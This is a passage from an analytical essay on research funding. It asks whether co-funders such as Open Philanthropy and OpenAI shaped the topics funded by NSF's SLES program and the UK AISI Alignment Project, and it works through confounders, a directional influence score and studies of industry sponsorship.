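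An analyst could also follow topics instead of programs. In the online appendix to a 2020 article, Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers describes sorting medical subject terms into those that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had requested in a targeted call and those it had not. An analyst could similarly take all of NSF's computing awards and compare how the topics named in the SLES call changed after 2023 with how the other topics changed. This would supply the missing baseline from before the call, but it would measure the effect of the whole call, including the parts that NSF would have written anyway.

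### Extra money

A co-funder's money lets an agency fund proposals further down the ranking. If those proposals differ from the ones at the top, the mix of topics changes even though nobody preferred one topic to another. In this invented example, the public budget would have paid for 33 projects, and the co-funder's money pays for 27 more.

| Rank | Projects funded | On mathematical theory | Share |
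|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33, public budget | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| 34–60, extra money | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| All | 60 | 21 | 35% |

Theory's share falls by 10 percentage points because the few theorists who applied were mostly ranked near the top, so the extra money went largely to other people. The change came from the co-funder's money rather than its preferences. The extra money is therefore a confounder if the question is whether the co-funder's preferences changed the awards, but not if the question is whether co-funding changed them.

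With the ranking, an analyst could count only the projects above the point where the public budget would have run out. Without it, the analyst can still calculate the range of shares a topic could have had without the extra money. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million that NSF announced for SLES. Suppose that NSF would have spent the other $15 million anyway, funding 15 projects instead of 20, and that one topic has 8 of the 20 awards, or 40 percent. Without the five extra projects, the topic's share would have been between 3 of 15 (20 percent), if all five were on that topic, and 8 of 15 (53 percent), if none were. Extra money alone could explain a difference from the comparator only if the comparator's share fell within that range.

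The range is much less useful for the Alignment Project, whose budget nearly doubled. If the original budget would have covered 33 of the 60 projects, a topic with 20 awards could have made up anywhere from 0 to 61 percent of those 33.

These ranges also depend on a guess about what the agency would have done alone. If NSF would have spent $20 million on SLES without a partner, Open Philanthropy's money funded no extra safety projects and freed NSF's money for something else. If NSF would not have run the program alone, every award is due to co-funding.

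### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

Researchers could also propose different work because the budget is larger. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects, using NIH's targeted calls. These calls are for research on a narrow subject and, according to Myers, usually award $2 million to $3 million. For each scientist and call, he measured how similar the requested research was to the scientist's earlier papers. Two texts scored as similar if both made heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere. He then looked at who applied. If a scientist passes up a large award for work on an unfamiliar subject but applies for a smaller one closer to their earlier research, that choice helps show how much money they would need to change subjects.

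*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the work, estimates that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common grants. Money affected who applied, but similarity to earlier work had a much larger effect. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

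The largest SLES projects each received $1.5 million, which a team shared over four years. If Myers's estimate applied to AI, few researchers would have moved far from their usual subjects for that amount. Any unusual topics in SLES would then mostly reflect who applied and who was selected. An analyst could check this by comparing each winner's award abstract with their earlier papers.

The estimate is probably too high for AI, though. Myers points out that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist can change subject without buying anything. Years of specialised training and a researcher's own interests would still discourage a change of subject. Economists in the Alignment Project may have avoided much of that difficulty by applying methods they already used to a new problem.

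Myers also studied the effects of winning an award by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. SLES could therefore have changed what its researchers worked on in 2025 even if their papers from 2030 show no effect.

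### Funders that joined the Alignment Project late

The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million after applications had closed, with new money from OpenAI, Microsoft and four other backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The £12 million increase was therefore more than the field's largest philanthropic funder had spent on such work that year.

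The dates below come from the timetable that UK AISI gave applicants and from the UK government's announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Project launches with over £15 million; backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences |
| 10 September 2025 | Deadline for first-stage applications |
| 15 October 2025 | Planned deadline for full proposals |
| 5–19 November 2025 | Planned decisions |
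| 20 February 2026 | Ministers announce the 60 awards and the new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft |

The dates support part of OpenAI's statement that its grant did not influence the selection process. Researchers applied five months before the announcement, so OpenAI's name could not have attracted or deterred many of them. OpenAI's grant also probably did not affect the published scope, which AISI had set by July.

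The dates don't show whether OpenAI's money affected the final choice. The government announced the grant in February, but the negotiations must have started earlier, possibly before AISI had decided which of the 101 shortlisted proposals to fund. A company that joined in November could have used the funders' right to score full proposals, but by January it was probably too late. OpenAI's statement also doesn't explain how the additional projects supported by the new money were chosen.

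The analyst could also use the ranking to check whether AISI spent the £12 million on the next proposals in order. If it did, the late funders had no visible effect on the choice. If it skipped some, the analyst could compare their topics with those of the proposals funded instead. AISI may have skipped proposals for reasons unrelated to the late funders, such as a failed financial check or a project too expensive for the remaining budget.

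OpenAI was also connected to the project before giving it any money. Transformer noted at the launch that Zico Kolter, one of the advisers AISI asked to guide the project's research, sat on OpenAI's board. Kolter was an obvious choice regardless of OpenAI, and there is no evidence that he acted on the company's behalf. But a funder can sometimes have a chance to influence a project before it joins.

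AISI's staff may also have had future funders in mind. Schmidt Sciences wrote at the launch that the project was "actively seeking additional supporters from any sector". Staff who hoped to attract funding from an AI company could have shortlisted more proposals that would appeal to such a company, even if none had asked them to.

### Prior agreement

Co-funders usually join programs whose aims they already share. Schmidt Sciences had its own AI safety program, with more than $10 million in grants, before it joined the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy described SLES as funding research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. As coded above, 6 of the 11 projects in the first SLES cohort aim at guarantees. That match would appear whether Open Philanthropy had asked NSF for such work or had decided to support work NSF already planned.

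The order of events is clearer for OpenAI's grant. In February 2026, OpenAI praised the Alignment Project for covering economic theory, game theory, cognitive science and information theory. But *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written while the fund still stood at £15 million, had already called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and mentioned three of the same subjects. AISI therefore chose these subjects before OpenAI contributed, and OpenAI probably joined partly because it liked them.

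The best check for SLES would be a dated record of how NSF wrote the call. If a passage on interpretability or "unknown unknowns" appears in an internal draft from before NSF first spoke to Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy didn't cause it. If the passage first appears after a meeting, influence is more likely, though NSF's staff could have had the idea themselves. Outsiders could request the drafts and the partners' agreement under freedom of information law, but agencies often withhold drafts.

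According to Myers's appendix, members of Congress regularly ask NIH for research on particular diseases, and Hegde and Sampat (2015) found that those diseases often appear in the grants NIH awards through targeted calls. However, NIH staff rarely issue a call on one requested topic alone. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against various pathogens. A co-funder's request might likewise become one of many topics in a call and affect few awards.

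NIH's staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund areas of science in which they have no active grants. The passages in the SLES call that have no counterpart in FMitF could have been written for the same reason, since an agency that starts a new program will naturally ask for things its old programs don't cover.

Selection can be fair even when a co-funder has influenced the call. If Open Philanthropy had persuaded NSF to mention interpretability, more researchers might have proposed it, and reviewers with no view on the subject would have funded more of it, without anyone breaking NSF's rules. OpenAI's assurance about the Alignment Project also concerns selection, so we can't use it to judge whether Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which were both there at the launch, influenced the project's scope.

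### Does the difference point towards the co-funder?

If a co-funder influenced a program, the awards should differ from the comparator's in the direction of the co-funder's own interests. To test this, the analyst needs three lists of topic shares: g for the solely public comparator, p for the grants that the co-funder makes by itself, and c for the co-funded program. The score is

d = (c − g)·(p − g) / |p − g|²

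The dot means multiplying the two differences topic by topic and adding the results. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between p and g. A score of 0 means no movement towards the co-funder's portfolio, 1 means movement all the way to it, and a negative score means movement away from it.

In an example with three topics, the public portfolio is g = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the co-funder's is p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the co-funded program's is c = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then c − g = (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and p − g = (−0.4, 0, 0.4). The numerator is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the denominator is 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.32. The score is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, so the co-funded program lies a quarter of the way from the public portfolio to the co-funder's.

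The same score can arise in a less suspicious way. With c = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), d is also 0.25, yet the third topic, the one the co-funder favours, hasn't grown at all. The awards lost by the first topic have all gone to the second, on which the co-funder and the public program spend equal shares. The analyst should therefore also calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

cos θ = (c − g)·(p − g) / (|c − g| |p − g|)

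It is 1 in the original example, where the program moved straight towards the co-funder, and 0.5 in the second, where much of the movement was in another direction.

With 20 awards in each program and the shares from the original example, the standard error of d is roughly 0.3, so chance alone could produce a score of 0.25 even if there were no movement.

### Trying the test on SLES

Open Philanthropy's alignment grants give a rough value for p. Its page sorts 23 recipients into research directions, with 5 on interpretability, 2 on measuring and forecasting risks, 7 on human feedback, 8 on truthful and honest AI, and 1 on something else. Combining human feedback with truthfulness, since both concern training a model to respond as people want, gives these shares:

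| Topic | Open Philanthropy's grants (p) | SLES, first 11 projects (c), strict coding | SLES, loose coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| Human feedback and truthfulness | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 4% | 100% | 64% |

On a strict reading, no SLES summary centres on any of Open Philanthropy's named directions. The three projects that the trade news site ExecutiveGov highlighted are typical. One develops safety-aware learning algorithms, and the other two develop forms of reinforcement learning. Under the loose coding, the four SLES projects that evaluate systems or search for failures count as measuring risks.

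Nobody has coded FMitF's awards, so g is unknown, but under the strict coding d is nearly the same for any plausible g. If FMitF's projects on learning systems also all fall under "other", SLES and FMitF are identical on this list and d is 0. If 5 percent of those projects are on interpretability, d is −0.04. The first SLES cohort therefore shows no sign of having moved towards Open Philanthropy's own grants.

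The loose coding shows how the test can mislead. Suppose 18 percent of FMitF projects were on measuring risks, against 36 percent of SLES projects, with the rest under "other". The score would then be 0.11, which suggests slight movement towards Open Philanthropy, but it is positive because SLES has a smaller share of "other" projects, a category that Open Philanthropy hardly funded. On measuring risks, the only named topic that differs, SLES would be further from Open Philanthropy than FMitF is, since Open Philanthropy gave that topic only 9 percent of its grants.

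More fundamentally, a co-funder's own grants may be a poor guide to what it wants from a joint program. Open Philanthropy could already fund interpretability directly, and may have supported SLES to get research on guarantees, which its own grants lacked. In explaining its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI similarly wrote that its own staff are suited to work requiring frontier models and a great deal of computing, and that independent researchers should explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. If an analyst used OpenAI's in-house research as p, a program that gave OpenAI exactly what it wanted could receive a negative score. In such cases, the funder's stated reasons for joining would be a better basis for p, but they are much harder to turn into percentages.

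A positive score wouldn't prove influence, because the whole field may have moved the same way. One check is to repeat the calculation with the grants of a similar philanthropy that had no part in the program. If SLES had moved as far towards that funder as towards Open Philanthropy, a general trend would be the simpler explanation. This check couldn't rule out prior agreement, because an agency that already shared its partner's particular interests would produce the same result as one that gave in to them.

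### What studies of industry sponsorship found

Research on company funding in other fields gives some reason to expect an effect. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that industry tends to favour work on products and processes that companies can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which showed strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the industry's position on policy and in court. The other ten asked researchers about sponsorship, and the researchers were generally aware that it could affect their choice of questions.

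The 19 comparisons have the same weakness as a comparison of award portfolios. Each looked at a single point in time, so a company that sponsors scientists who already work on its products would look the same as one that persuades scientists to start. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, explained at a workshop on health research that comparing studies by sponsor can show that a bias exists but not how it came about (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). The National Academies recommend case studies, interviews and internal documents for finding out how. The seven studies of documents are therefore the strongest evidence in the review that companies set out to change research agendas, though an industry whose documents became public may have behaved worse than most.

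The review is more relevant to Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI than to Open Philanthropy, which has no products to sell. It also covers industry sponsorship in general, not programs like FAI in which a public agency chooses the projects. The closest parallel in such programs would be a call for proposals that steers researchers towards a company's technologies, as FAI's list of application areas may have done.

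Other researchers have found no such effect. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that some studies found that links with industry skewed university research towards private needs, while others did not. It criticises both groups of studies for looking only at direct links, such as sponsorship and contracts, because a company's interests can also influence researchers who have never taken its money.

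### Why finding no difference doesn't rule out influence

Indirect influence could make a co-funded program and its comparator more alike. If the two program officers who worked on both SLES and FMitF found Open Philanthropy's ideas persuasive, they could have encouraged similar work in FMitF, whose 2024 call came after the first SLES round. Open Philanthropy would then have influenced both programs, and subtracting one from the other would remove the effect of that influence. Comparing SLES with FMitF awards from 2022 and earlier would avoid this but bring back the problem of timing.

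Two influences can also cancel each other. Suppose Open Philanthropy's involvement raised interpretability's share of SLES by 10 percentage points, while NSF's demand for a validation plan lowered it by 10. The share would match the comparator's even though Open Philanthropy had a substantial effect. In the Alignment Project, one funder might prefer theory and another experiments, so the portfolio could look neutral even if both affected individual decisions. With so few awards, the test could also miss a real difference.

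A co-funder may have its largest effect on whether a program exists. If NSF created SLES only because Open Philanthropy offered to help pay for it, the philanthropy moved up to $15 million of public money into AI safety. The resulting projects could still have the same mix of topics as FMitF's, because topic shares don't depend on the size of a program. To detect this effect, the analyst would have to compare NSF's total spending on AI safety before and after the partnership, and find out what NSF would otherwise have done with the money.

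Topic labels can also miss a co-funder's influence on how researchers frame a question, which Bero and her colleagues include among the points at which bias can enter. Researchers studying fairness in speech recognition might try to reduce the error rate for speakers with certain accents, or they might examine whether employers should use the technology to screen job applicants at all. A company that sells speech recognition would probably prefer the first project. If FAI had funded only projects of that kind and ordinary NSF programs had funded both, a coder using the labels "fairness" and "speech" would have found no difference between the programs' awards.
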